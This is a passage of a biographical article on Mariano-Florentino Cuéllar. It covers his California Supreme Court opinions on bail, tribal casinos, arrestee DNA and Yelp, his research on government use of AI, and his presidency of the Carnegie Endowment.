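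The district attorneys of San Bernardino and San Diego counties argued that Humphrey could not rely on general guarantees of due process and equal protection, because the Eighth Amendment deals specifically with excessive bail. Cuéllar replied in a footnote that Humphrey was challenging the judge's failure to consider his means or any alternative when setting bail, rather than the amount as such. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, which supports prosecutors in such cases, lists the decision as a loss. The conservative Federalist Society published a more neutral summary, according to which the court had "ratified the concerns" of the movement against money bail.

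The 7 to 0 vote is weaker evidence of consensus building than it would usually be on such a contested subject, because the two sides in the case already agreed on the outcome. California's attorney general had accepted in the appeals court that Humphrey deserved a new hearing, and had stopped defending bail decisions that ignored ability to pay. Neither side asked the Supreme Court to review the case. The justices took it on their own initiative after the San Francisco district attorney and others requested it.

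The opinion also left open the hard question of how to reconcile two clauses of California's constitution. One guarantees bail except for listed crimes, while a later one says that a person "may" be released and puts public safety first. Cuéllar declined to decide the question because no judge had denied Humphrey bail outright. Courthouse News noted at the time that the ruling did not settle when a judge should jail someone before trial. Leaving the question open probably made it easier to get seven votes, though the justices' discussions are secret and the reason Cuéllar gave is a normal one for a court.

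The Daily Journal reported that Cuéllar's bail ruling met "near-statewide resistance" from judges and prosecutors, and appeals courts disagreed about whether a judge could ever set bail higher than a defendant could pay. The court took up bail again five years later in the case of Gerald Kowalczyk, whom police had arrested in January 2021 after he used lost credit cards to buy a hamburger. He was still in jail when Cuéllar's opinion came out that March, according to The Marshall Project (2026).

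In *In re Kowalczyk* (2026), the court unanimously held that, apart from capital cases, judges may deny bail only for the crimes listed in the state constitution. Otherwise, they must generally set bail at an amount the defendant can reasonably attain. Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero wrote that this second rule followed largely from *Humphrey*. The decision left Cuéllar's principle fully intact, but many defendants had waited five years for courts to apply it.

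### The governor and the casino

In *United Auburn Indian Community of the Auburn Rancheria v. Newsom* (2020), Cuéllar wrote for a divided court about executive power. A 1988 federal law generally bars casinos on land that the government acquires for a tribe after that year. One exception applies if the interior secretary finds that a casino would benefit the tribe without harming the surrounding community, and the state's governor concurs.

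The Enterprise Rancheria of Maidu Indians asked for land in Yuba County in 2002, and Brown concurred in 2012. United Auburn, a tribe with a casino about 20 miles away, sued, arguing that no California law allowed a governor to concur. One appeals court sided with Brown. In *Stand Up for California! v. California*, a dispute over a different site, another court ruled in 2016 that he had no such power.

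California's constitution did not mention concurrence. Voters had banned Nevada-style casinos in 1984. In 2000 they passed Proposition 1A, which allowed the governor to negotiate agreements called compacts for tribal casinos "on Indian lands in California in accordance with federal law". The governor's lawyers argued that these words implied a power to concur. Cuéllar disagreed, but he upheld Brown's decision on other grounds. Federal law counts land held in trust for a tribe as Indian land, so Proposition 1A had lifted the casino ban on that land too, and nothing in the constitution now forbade the governor to concur. Governors had long approved or refused federal plans for matters such as estuaries and hazardous waste sites, usually without a state statute authorizing them to do so. Another state law made the governor California's official channel of communication with the federal government.

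To fill the remaining gap, Cuéllar borrowed from a famous 1952 opinion on presidential power, in which US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson described a "zone of twilight" where the legislature has said nothing and the executive may act. Cuéllar placed the governor's concurrence in that zone. He stressed that lawmakers could end the power at any time, as Arizona's legislature had, and noted that a California bill requiring the legislature's approval had failed in 2018.

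The vote was 5 to 2. Ming Chin, Carol Corrigan and Kruger joined Cuéllar, as did Richard Fybel, an appeals judge who sat in place of Joshua Groban, a former aide to Brown. Cantil-Sakauye and Liu dissented. Cantil-Sakauye argued that voters had approved compacts "and only compacts", and that an average voter would not have seen a further power hidden in the measure. The power was important because the governor's concurrence was the only state official's approval that federal law required for a casino on such land.

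Cuéllar answered that his opinion did not make the governor "Emperor of tribal gaming", because a casino still depended on the tribe, the interior secretary and the terms of a compact. Interior secretaries had asked governors to concur only 16 times nationwide in 31 years, and governors had agreed 10 times.

That answers the fear of unchecked power better than it answers the argument about voters. Cuéllar admitted that the ballot materials arguably showed the measure was aimed mainly at casinos that needed no concurrence, but he relied on the legal meaning of "Indian lands", which few voters would have known. His reassurance about the legislature is also weaker than it sounds, because governors can veto bills that limit their own power.

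The case concerned a decision by Governor Jerry Brown, who had appointed both Cuéllar and Liu, and the two justices voted on opposite sides. The Enterprise casino had already opened when the court ruled.

### DNA from people not yet convicted

Cuéllar took a much narrower view of the government's power in *People v. Buza* (2018). In January 2009, a San Francisco police officer saw Mark Buza running from a police car whose tires were burning. At the jail, Buza refused to swab his cheek for a DNA sample. Proposition 69, which voters passed in 2004, required a sample from every adult arrested for a felony and made refusal a crime. A jury convicted Buza of arson and of refusing to give the sample.

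While Buza's appeal was pending, the US Supreme Court upheld a similar but narrower Maryland law. California's justices therefore had to decide whether their own constitution protected him when the federal one might not. They upheld his conviction 4 to 3. Kruger, writing for the majority, decided only that the state could demand DNA from someone validly arrested for a serious crime such as arson. She did not rule on people whom prosecutors never charge or a court later clears. Those two groups make up about a third of the more than 200,000 people arrested for felonies in California each year, according to Governing.

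Cuéllar wrote a 32-page dissent, joined by Liu and Dennis Perluss, an appeals judge filling a vacant seat. Liu also wrote his own dissent. Cuéllar began with the state constitution, which, unlike the federal one, lists privacy among people's inalienable rights. The state said it needed DNA to identify people in custody, but he noted that by its own figures a DNA profile took about 30 days to produce and a fingerprint check about 27 minutes. He concluded that the real purpose was to solve other crimes, and for that the police normally need some reason to suspect the particular person. A DNA sample also reveals far more than a fingerprint does, including family relationships and the risk of disease.

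He also objected that police could take the sample before a judge had reviewed the arrest, and that people who were cleared had to apply to have their records removed. Waiting for a judge would add at most 48 hours to a process that already took a month. The legislature had passed a replacement law that required a judge's review first and automatic removal of records, to take effect if the court struck down the existing rules.

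Kruger responded that DNA sometimes catches people whom fingerprints would miss, and that misusing a sample is a felony. She also thought the US Supreme Court's reading of nearly identical words deserved weight where California's court had not already ruled on the question. Cuéllar replied that the order in which two courts reach a question should not determine Californians' rights. He accused the majority of disregarding *stare decisis*, the rule that courts follow their own precedents.

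Kaiser admired the dissent, which he thought could have served as a majority opinion, but found a serious omission. In 1982 California voters passed Proposition 8, which stopped courts from excluding evidence in criminal trials when a search violated only the state constitution. Proposition 8 had overridden six of the eight decisions Cuéllar cited as giving Californians more protection than federal law, but he never mentioned the measure. The omission does not defeat his conclusion, because Buza's case was not about excluding evidence and so the measure did not apply. But it makes his history of steadily broader rights look more settled than it was. He addressed only a related argument, that courts should defer to a law because voters passed it, and replied that the constitution binds voters and legislators equally.

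### An order to Yelp

Three months later Cuéllar dissented again, in *Hassell v. Bird* (2018). Dawn Hassell, a San Francisco lawyer, had sued a former client, Ava Bird, over hostile reviews on the website Yelp. Bird did not respond, so Hassell won by default, and the trial judge ordered Yelp to take the reviews down. Yelp, which had not been a party to the case, objected that section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post.

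The court sided with Yelp by 4 to 3, but no majority agreed on the reason. Cantil-Sakauye, writing also for Chin and Corrigan, held that section 230 barred the order, and that Hassell could not get around the law by leaving Yelp out of the suit. Kruger cast the fourth vote, but stressed that courts generally cannot bind a party that has had no chance to defend itself. Liu and Cuéllar wrote separate dissents, and Therese Stewart, a visiting appeals judge, joined Cuéllar's. Cuéllar read section 230 as protecting websites from lawsuits that blame them for their users' words. Hassell was not seeking money from Yelp, and in Cuéllar's view the law did not excuse a company from helping to carry out a judgment against someone else.

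Yelp and the many internet companies that supported it feared that businesses would use uncontested lawsuits to erase bad reviews. That is a real danger when the only person who could defend the review never comes to court, as happened here. Cuéllar was concerned about people who could prove defamation and still see the words stay online, so technology companies had little reason to see him as an ally in 2018.

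### Who voted with him

Neither Cuéllar's biographies nor the commentary on these cases gives figures for how often he dissented, how many of his opinions were unanimous, or how often he agreed with justices appointed by Republican governors. The four cases show how he voted in high-stakes cases, but they are a poor sample of his six years on the court, because it decides most cases unanimously and the split ones attract attention.

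| Case | Cuéllar's part | Vote | Republican appointees on his side |
|---|---|---|---|
| *People v. Buza* (2018) | Dissented | 4 to 3 | None |
| *Hassell v. Bird* (2018) | Dissented | 4 to 3 | None |
| *United Auburn* (2020) | Wrote for the majority | 5 to 2 | Chin, Corrigan |
| *In re Humphrey* (2021) | Wrote for the court | 7 to 0 | Cantil-Sakauye, Corrigan |

The two later cases went better for Cuéllar, but they concerned different subjects and the court's membership had changed, so the results don't show a change of character. Groban joined the court in 2019, and Governor Gavin Newsom's appointee Martin Jenkins replaced Chin in 2020.

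### Interpreters in the courts

Cuéllar also had a large administrative job involving language access in the state's courts. Nearly seven million Californians speak limited English. The state had long guaranteed them an interpreter in criminal trials but seldom in civil ones, so a tenant facing eviction or a parent in a custody dispute might have to rely on a relative, even a child, to interpret. In 2013 the US Justice Department told California's courts that they were falling short of federal civil rights law.

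A state law that took effect in January 2015 let courts provide free interpreters in civil cases regardless of a person's income. Domestic violence cases had priority when money was short. That month the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, adopted a plan with 75 recommendations, including one to provide interpreters in all civil cases. Cantil-Sakauye then chose Cuéllar to lead the task force that would carry out the plan.

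In 2015 only a handful of California's 58 trial courts offered interpreters in every type of civil case. Within about three years, most reported that they could. The improvement is large, but it is based on the courts' own reports and does not measure the quality of the interpreting. Others had written the plan before Cuéllar took over, and the legislature increased the interpreter budget to pay for it. The task force also tested interpreting by video, which the interpreters' union distrusted. Cuéllar's part was to get the plan working across dozens of independently run courts over which he had no direct authority. The work resembled his White House work on food safety, but this time he was formally in charge and stayed for years.

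### His way of judging

Cuéllar retired from the court in 2021, after more than six years, to lead the Carnegie Endowment, according to At the Lectern's *Former Justice Cuéllar takes new corporate AI position* (2026). His opinions read like the work of someone who had taught administrative law. He wanted to know how a rule worked in practice, how long each step took and whether officials could reach the same goal with less harm. He compared 27 minutes with 30 days in *Buza*, and asked in *Humphrey* whether an ankle monitor would serve the same purpose as jail.

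Cuéllar was willing to uphold executive power. In *United Auburn*, he let a governor act where the law was silent, because the legislature could step in later. He was much stricter when the government wanted to detain someone or keep their genetic data. His concern about data fits with the research on AI and government he kept publishing while on the bench.

His record as a conciliator is mixed. In *Humphrey*, he wrote an opinion that Liu and Corrigan both signed, and he left open a question that the case did not require the court to answer. In *Buza*, Kruger assembled a majority with a narrower ruling, while Cuéllar wanted the court to address the larger question and was willing to lose over it. He could also be cutting about colleagues he disagreed with, including the chief justice, who had trusted him with the interpreter program.

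## Research on AI and government, 2016 to 2024

Cuéllar began publishing on AI while he was a judge. In 2016, his second year on the California Supreme Court, he gave a keynote at the University of Pennsylvania about government agencies that let software make decisions for them. The talk drew on a working paper, "Cyberdelegation and the Administrative State", and he turned the talk into four short essays. The Regulatory Review introduced them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative State* (2016). He worked on the subject for the next eight years, usually with co-authors.

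### When software decides a disability claim

Cuéllar used "cyberdelegation" to mean a government agency's reliance on computer programs to make decisions. An American agency that denies a benefit or fines a company generally has to explain why, and a court can check the explanation against the evidence and the law. This assumes that someone at the agency reasoned their way to the decision.

Cuéllar used disability pay for veterans as one example in *The Surprising Use of Automation by Regulatory Agencies* (The Regulatory Review, 2016). The Department of Veterans Affairs rates each veteran's disability from zero to 100 percent and pays accordingly. Employees called raters used to set the figure, but in 2013 the department launched a system that calculated it solely from the symptoms a veteran reported on a questionnaire. The department wanted less paperwork and more consistent ratings.

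In *Robo-Bureaucrats*, an article about Cuéllar's paper in the libertarian magazine Reason, Bailey (2016) reports that the new system was faster but could not tell when a veteran was exaggerating, and that it consistently awarded more than human raters had. Raters could overrule the program, but each override went to a supervisor, and managers wanted claims approved quickly. In 2014 raters overrode it in fewer than 2 percent of 1.4 million decisions. The program tended to overpay, so it is hard to believe that the rate was low simply because the program was usually right. Officially a person made each decision, but a rater asked to justify a rating of 40 percent might have had little to add beyond the veteran's answers and the program's result.

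Cuéllar described four risks in The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks* (2016):

- **Goals:** Someone must tell the program what to maximize. People who all want safe food at a reasonable cost still disagree about the details, and a program can settle those disagreements without anyone noticing.
- **Human judgment:** Software may screen out habits of mind that look like errors but are useful. People often give one person's story more weight than statistics, for example, and Cuéllar connected this with empathy and with the ability to explain a decision to the public.
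- **Security:** Hackers could interfere with the programs or use them to attack industry.
- **Public debate:** Citizens cannot argue with a decision that officials themselves are unable to explain.

He also warned that agencies would find it difficult to stop using a program once employees depended on it, because the agencies would start to lose the expertise they needed to work without one.

Cuéllar was not against automation. He pointed out that human officials can be biased, inconsistent and overconfident, and that some travelers might prefer a computer to a prejudiced border agent. Several of his examples came from his earlier work. He imagined neural networks (programs that learn patterns from data) predicting how criminals would adapt to money-laundering controls, and software choosing which foreign food factories to inspect.

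Most of the legal remedies Cuéllar proposed were for courts to apply. Under a doctrine that grew out of *Morgan v. United States*, judges presume that officials properly considered the decisions they signed. In *Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cuéllar suggested weakening this presumption when officials rely on methods too opaque for them to understand. He also wanted judges to compare an agency's stated reasons with the method it had actually used. A veteran could then ask whether the rater had examined the claim or just accepted the number. Cuéllar acknowledged that this would raise difficult questions about how much internal material an agency must hand over.

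In the same essay, Cuéllar discussed future software that could rewrite much of its own code. He thought its long-term effects would be hard to predict and might include "unexpected rapid growth of analytical capacity". That concern is closer to AI safety research than to ordinary administrative law, and he raised it about five years before Anthropic was founded.

Cary Coglianese, who directed the Penn program that had invited Cuéllar, was less worried about the law. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) concluded that machine learning, in which a program learns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote, can fit comfortably within the law on delegation, due process, discrimination and transparency, according to the abstract in The Living Library. They agreed that some uses might need extra safeguards.

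Cuéllar doubted that courts would notice when an official had left a decision to software. He never argued that automated decisions were generally illegal, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The veterans' program supports his doubt, because a court that does not ask how a rater reached a figure will not discover that the rater deferred to the software.

*The Automated Administrative State* (2020) goes further than Cuéllar did. It describes agencies that automated benefit decisions to contain costs, and programmers who built mistaken rules into the systems. It argues more broadly that agencies owe their authority to expertise and judgment, so handing both to software weakens the case for having agencies at all. Cuéllar also warned about lost expertise, but he asked agencies to experiment while keeping people involved.

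### Counting AI in the federal government

In 2016 Cuéllar had only scattered examples to work with. The Administrative Conference of the United States, on whose council he had served until 2015, later commissioned a full study. The resulting report, *Government by Algorithm* (2020), was the first broad survey of AI in federal agencies. Its four lead authors were David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho of Stanford, Catherine Sharkey of New York University, and Cuéllar, who was still on the court and a visiting professor at Stanford.

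The study grew out of a winter 2019 policy practicum, a course in which students from Stanford and New York University did research for a real client. Lawyers and computer scientists worked together, and the students visited agencies and interviewed officials. Three members of Cuéllar's court staff helped with research and editing.

The team started with about 300 federal bodies. It removed those with fewer than 400 employees, along with military and intelligence organizations, whose work is largely secret. This left 142. Between January and August 2019, researchers searched agency websites, news reports, congressional testimony and other public material for uses of machine learning. They did not count older kinds of automation.

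| What the survey found | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies planning, testing or using AI | 64 of 142 | 45% |
| Uses of AI in full operation | 53 of 157 | about a third |
| Uses built by the agency's own staff | 84 of 157 | 53% |
| Uses that were clearly sophisticated | not given | 12% |

The 45 percent figure includes agencies that were only planning to use AI. Cuéllar later blurred the distinction between planned and actual use when he wrote in an essay that 64 federal bodies "employ" 157 AI tools. About 7 percent of the agencies accounted for 70 percent of the uses. For most of the tools, public documents did not contain enough detail to determine what method the agency used.

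According to the contributors' page, Cuéllar co-wrote the summary, the introduction and two case studies, one on border control and one on public comments and complaints. He is not listed as an author of the survey chapter or any of the detailed recommendation chapters.

### Faces at the border, drafts at Social Security

Cuéllar wrote the border chapter with Ho and two of the students. Customs and Border Protection, the agency that checks people and goods entering the country, was switching from documents to facial recognition as its main way of identifying travelers. A camera takes a traveler's picture, and software compares it with photographs the government already holds. In June 2018 Orlando's airport became the first to use the system on all travelers, and at least 17 others followed. People could opt out, but in an audit of 12 flights only 16 passengers did.

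The chapter's criticisms resemble those in Cuéllar's 2018 DNA dissent. The agency had obtained decades of passport photos from the State Department without asking the people in them. It deleted pictures of citizens after confirming their identity but could keep those of foreigners for up to 15 years. One agreement left airlines free to use the images commercially.

The agency had also introduced the system without first inviting public comment. In 2011 a federal appeals court had required airport security officials to invite comment on body scanners, and the authors thought the same requirement might apply to facial recognition, but they admitted that the agency could claim a national security exemption.

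The agency relied heavily on contractors that kept their methods secret. When an eye-scanning system failed, officials could not find out why because the technology was proprietary. The authors concluded that an agency in this position cannot fix its own tools or recognize an attack on them.

His other case study was about public participation. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 21 million comments, only 8 percent of them unique. The law requires agencies to consider comments, and no staff could read that many. Software can group the duplicates, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give a million copies of one letter.

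The chapter on the Social Security Administration, by Ho and a student, describes a better way to use software in disability claims. In 2016 the agency received more than 2.5 million claims, and nearly 700,000 reached the hearing stage. Some of the agency's judges approved over 90 percent of the cases they heard, while others approved under 10 percent.

A lawyer there, Kurt Glaze, had taught himself to program and built a tool called Insight, which checks a draft decision for more than 30 kinds of possible error. It might flag a citation to a regulation that does not exist, or a finding that a claimant is fit for a job that demands more than the claimant can do. The judge then decides whether to change anything.

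In the Veterans Affairs disability program, software proposed an answer that people rarely challenged. Social Security officials instead reasoned through disability claims first and then used software to check their work, so a court still had an official's reasons to review.

Insight was sensibly designed, but its benefits were less certain. In a survey by the agency's inspector general, 80 percent of respondents found the warnings accurate, but only 30 percent thought the tool saved time. One of Insight's checks relied on an official directory of occupations last updated in the late 1990s.

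### What the authors recommended

Their most practical proposal was a test they called benchmarking. An agency would set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide without AI, then compare the results with those of the AI-assisted cases. The comparison would have exposed the overpayments at Veterans Affairs without anyone having to understand the program's code. It would also show whether employees were deferring to a program too easily.

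The authors also wanted agencies to hire more technical staff. They observed that good tools such as Insight came from people who knew both the law and the software. Cuéllar co-wrote their policy brief, *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), six years before he joined Anthropic, which sells AI to governments. The brief credited "public-spirited technologists – not profit-driven private contractors" with many of the best systems.

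They avoided a single rule on transparency. Publishing the code of a benefits program could help claimants challenge mistakes, but publishing the code that selects companies for fraud investigations would help dishonest firms avoid selection. They also discussed letting the public comment before an agency adopts certain tools, and creating a board to oversee AI across the government.

In December 2020, Cuéllar's former colleagues at the Administrative Conference of the United States issued *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which lists issues for agencies to consider, including the risk of displacing human judgment.

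### Federal use by 2026

The survey's figures describe the federal government in 2019 and are now out of date. In December 2022 Congress required agencies to publish inventories of their current and planned uses of AI, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted 1,110 uses at just 11 agencies in 2024, nearly twice as many as a year earlier.

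The source of the technology has changed too. By 2026 agencies were also using general-purpose models from private companies, so President Trump's February order to stop using Anthropic's products could affect the whole government. The Pentagon complained that it would depend on a supplier's "black box", a harsher version of the complaint about contractors in the border chapter. *Government by Algorithm* had not covered the military, where the conflict with Anthropic began.

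The problem Cuéllar raised in 2016 remains. He wanted courts to compare an agency's stated reasons with its actual method, but this is difficult when one program shapes both. Social Security, for example, requires its disability examiners to use a program called eCAT for initial decisions. The program takes them through a series of screens, then produces the official explanation that judges later review. If the program closes off a line of analysis, the explanation will not mention it and the court will have no reason to ask about it, according to Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*.

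Legal scholars disagree about how new the difficulty is. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) traces it to the Interstate Commerce Commission, a nineteenth-century railroad regulator that needed economists, statistics and telegraph networks. Elected politicians could not easily follow such work either. But the railroad experts could at least explain their conclusions to each other, whereas the engineers of a complex AI model may not know why it produced a particular result.

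### Private power and public rules

Cuéllar's other regular co-author was Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago. With Huq, he turned from the government's own AI to the companies that develop and use AI. Their first major article on the subject, *Economies of Surveillance*, assessed Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* in the Harvard Law Review. Zuboff, a longtime Harvard Business School professor, argued that technology companies were taking control of data about people's lives much as English landowners had enclosed common land.

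Cuéllar and Huq praised Zuboff's account of the harm to privacy but thought she exaggerated. They doubted that the data economy was a complete break with the past and gave more weight to its benefits than she did. They were also wary of her reliance on the state for a remedy, because governments want the same data as companies do and extensive state control over it could endanger liberty and democracy.

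Zuboff makes her strongest case for a real break with the past in *Caveat Usor*, where she describes a new kind of inequality, the growing gap between what people can know and what others can know about them. Hidden systems for collecting and analyzing data maintain this gap. Cuéllar and Huq's historical examples partly answer her. Early factory owners used timekeepers and informers to watch their workers, so profitable surveillance is not new. But Zuboff has the better argument about visibility, because people using a website usually cannot see what the company has predicted about them, whereas a mill worker could see the clock. This matters for policy because people cannot object to a prediction they do not know exists.

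Amy Kapczynski of Yale also criticized Zuboff, for different reasons. In *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, she argued that the law already shields private power from voters through rules on property, commercial speech and trade. She was not replying to Cuéllar and Huq, but her argument poses a difficulty for theirs. If courts and trade agreements prevent legislators from acting, a state too weak to regulate may be a more immediate danger than one that controls too much.

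Cuéllar and Huq came closer to this view in *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Knight Institute essay from January 2022. They feared that without workable public rules, companies would govern themselves through bodies such as Facebook's "Supreme Court", the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts. They doubted the legitimacy of private institutions that replace democratic regulation. Four years later Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a private body that has a different task but is open to some of the same doubts.

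The essay mainly proposed regulating the "AI system", meaning the software together with the institution that uses it and the policy it carries out. Under this proposal, regulators would ask mainly what policy the system puts into effect, and only secondarily whether it violates someone's rights.

Cuéllar and Huq give the example of a program that predicts who will succeed as a teacher. Its designers may set it to avoid recommending bad teachers even if it then rejects many good ones. A rejected applicant may have no legal claim, since nobody has a right to a teaching job. But this design choice determines who gets work and what kind of teachers children have, so Cuéllar and Huq want public officials to examine it openly.

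This is in tension with Cuéllar's DNA dissent, which rested on the right to privacy in California's constitution. His two roles explain much of the difference, because a judge has to rule on the rights the parties claim, while a legislature can consider everyone the system affects. Still, a policy approach offers less protection to an unpopular minority, whose interests a majority may be willing to sacrifice. Cuéllar and Huq gave rights a smaller role than his judicial opinions had, though they did not propose to abolish them.

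In *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, Cuéllar and Huq returned to government use of AI and considered rules that an algorithm helps to define or enforce. They thought it almost certain that regulators or the companies they oversee would adopt such methods. They also thought that good results would depend mostly on what people used the methods for.

### Working with computer scientists

By 2020 Cuéllar chaired the board of AI Now, a research institute known for criticizing the technology industry, and sat on the board of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which works closely with companies. He was also affiliated with Stanford's Center for AI Safety. These groups often disagree about which dangers of AI matter most.

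He then served on a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, chaired the group, officially named the Committee on Responsible Computing Research: Ethics and Governance of Computing Research and Its Applications. In its 2022 report, *Fostering Responsible Computing Research*, the committee urged researchers to consider a project's social effects from the start instead of after its release. No particular recommendation in the report can be traced to Cuéllar.

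In December 2024 he and eight co-authors published *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*. His co-authors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist; David Patterson, a computer scientist who also worked at Google; and John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who chaired Google's parent company. The group consulted Barack Obama and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, among others. It saw a risk that the AI community would split between people who wanted no rules and people who wanted too many. It called on those who build AI to work deliberately for the public good and proposed 18 research milestones toward that goal.

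In his work with Huq, Cuéllar had given democratic institutions the central role and was suspicious of corporate self-government. The 2024 paper relied more on the goodwill of AI developers, several of whom co-wrote it. By then he was also helping to lead the working group advising California on what the law should require of AI developers.

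## President of the Carnegie Endowment, 2021 to 2026

The Carnegie Endowment, founded in 1910, publishes research, supports diplomacy and trains people for careers in international affairs. By 2025 it had more than 170 scholars in 20 countries. Its trustees announced Cuéllar's appointment on 16 September 2021, and he started on 1 November. He succeeded William Burns, whom President Biden had chosen to run the CIA.

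In the Carnegie Endowment's announcement (2021), Cuéllar said he wanted to work on climate change, the effects of new technology on governments and geopolitics, mass migration, and rivalry between great powers. One of his first tasks would be to reopen a West Coast office, in Silicon Valley.

The president of a research institute typically raises money, hires senior staff, and decides where to open offices and which programs to start, but does not decide what its scholars conclude. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy and attributes the views in each publication to its authors alone. A Carnegie paper on AI is therefore not a statement of Cuéllar's opinion, even if he helped raise money for it. His own views from these years are clearest in a report on nuclear weapons that he co-chaired and a long interview about AI diplomacy.

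### From Moscow to Berlin

Russia invaded Ukraine less than four months after Cuéllar started. Carnegie had run a center in Moscow for 28 years and employed some of the best-known analysts of Russian politics there. On 8 April 2022 Russia's Justice Ministry removed the center from the register of foreign organizations, along with Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, according to Amnesty International's *Russia* (2022). The ministry cited violations of Russian law without specifying them, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Analysts Join Exodus as Political Think Tanks Shuttered* (2022). Andrei Kolesnikov, one of the center's leading analysts, said he was staying in Russia.

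In the Carnegie Endowment's *Statement on Closing of Carnegie Moscow Center* (2022), Cuéllar expressed regret, predicted that the closure would deepen Russia's isolation, and promised that Carnegie's experts would keep studying the region. In April 2023, the endowment opened the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center in Berlin. Its director was Alexander Gabuev, a specialist in Russian foreign policy and relations with China who had worked for Carnegie since 2015. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) named nine other experts on his team, including Kolesnikov.

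The Russian government put Carnegie on its list of "foreign agents" the same month, according to Meduza's *Russia declares Carnegie Endowment and publication Agentstvo ‘foreign agents’* (2023), and added Gabuev in May. Prosecutors later declared the endowment "undesirable", which made it a crime in Russia even to share its articles online. By May 2025 Gabuev was in the Interior Ministry's database of wanted people, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Issues Arrest Warrant for Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center Director* (2025). A source told Russian state media that he was accused of, among other things, failing to label his Telegram posts as the work of a foreign agent.

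Cuéllar had no say in the closure, but he and the trustees chose to rebuild the program elsewhere and did so within about a year. Carnegie kept much of its expertise on Russia but lost its presence in the country, and its Russian readers now take a legal risk. The episode gave Cuéllar experience of leading an organization that a government had singled out. It provides little evidence of his skill as a negotiator, because Moscow had not offered to negotiate.

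### Singapore, Palo Alto and research on AI

Carnegie's work on China also moved. In 2010 the endowment had opened a center in Beijing with Tsinghua University, which it presented as a way to improve understanding between China and the United States (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). It still listed Beijing among its centers when it appointed Cuéllar in 2021, but by April 2023 it gave the center's location only as "East Asia". It later counted Singapore among the offices opened under him. Damien Ma, an expert on China's political economy, became the center's director in December 2025 and works from Singapore, according to *Damien Ma Joins Carnegie China as Director* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

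The West Coast office, Carnegie California, opened in Palo Alto, next to Stanford, in June 2023. Cuéllar argued that Carnegie needed to reach people outside Washington who make important decisions about technology, climate and democracy. The office's founding director, Ian Klaus, had worked on the diplomacy of cities and states. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) listed technology governance among the office's main subjects, along with relations across the Pacific and the role of regions in climate policy and migration.

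When the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced Cuéllar's departure, it credited him with building its expertise on AI. Stanford Law School's later biography, *Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar*, also says that AI research expanded during his presidency. Both accounts come from his employers, and neither gives a budget or a number of researchers, so the size of the expansion is hard to judge.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie California* features a 2026 survey on AI by Klaus, the pollster Mark Baldassare, Rachel George and two colleagues. Carnegie India made a podcast series about that year's AI summit in Delhi. Its guests included Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who had chaired the summit's working group on sharing AI resources more widely, and Raymond Ononiwu, the founder of a technology company, who discussed what AI development should look like from an African perspective. Cuéllar's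 part in such projects was to give researchers the offices and programs to work in.

### Adviser to the Biden administration

During Biden's presidency, Cuéllar also sat on two boards of outside advisers, according to Stanford Law School. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board gives the president an independent opinion on how well the intelligence agencies are working. The Foreign Affairs Policy Board advises the secretary of state, and Antony Blinken, the secretary at the time, chose its members.

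Neither board runs an agency or makes policy. The intelligence board deals with classified material, so outsiders see little of what it recommends. Cuéllar's appointments show that senior officials trusted him and wanted his advice, but they don't show whether those officials followed it.

They also added to his ties with Democratic administrations, as did his connections at Carnegie. Burns, his predecessor, had gone to work for Biden. Penny Pritzker, who chaired the trustees when they hired Cuéllar, had been Obama's commerce secretary. In June 2026 the trustees chose Avril Haines, Biden's director of national intelligence, to succeed him from 28 September (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The board has also had prominent Republicans, including Robert Zoellick, a former World Bank president, who praised Cuéllar's appointment. Even so, a Trump official could easily see the Carnegie presidency as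 a job for Democrats between government posts.

### A bipartisan task force on nuclear weapons

Cuéllar's main attempt to work across party lines in these years was the Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security. Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to countries or groups that lack them. Carnegie set up the task force in October 2024 with Harvard's Belfer Center and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) said the group aimed to produce a consensus report by mid-2025. The report came out on 22 September 2025.

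One of Cuéllar's two co-chairs, Ernest Moniz, leads the Nuclear Threat Initiative and was Obama's energy secretary. The other, Meghan O'Sullivan, is the director of the Belfer Center and worked on Iraq in George W. Bush's White House. The Carnegie Endowment's *Bipartisan Task Force Calls for Revitalized U.S. Strategy to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation* (2025) lists 13 other members, including people from both parties. Bob Corker had been a Republican senator, Stephen Hadley had been Bush's national security adviser, and Kori Schake worked at the conservative American Enterprise Institute. Sam Nunn had been a Democratic senator, and Susan Rice, Wendy Sherman and Daniel Poneman had held senior posts under Democratic presidents.

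The task force was bipartisan, though its membership leaned somewhat toward Democrats. More important for Cuéllar's later job, its Republicans came from the party's older foreign policy establishment and did not include those then running the government. No member is listed as having held a post under Trump, and Corker had feuded publicly with Trump while in the Senate.

The group met four times over ten months, and staff also spoke to members individually. Its model was a committee that President Lyndon Johnson appointed after China's first nuclear test in 1964, led by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary. That committee had to decide whether the United States should try to stop any more countries from getting the bomb or accept that some friendly ones would. It unanimously recommended trying to stop them all. Johnson had asked for that committee's advice, but three private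 institutions started the 2025 project on their own.

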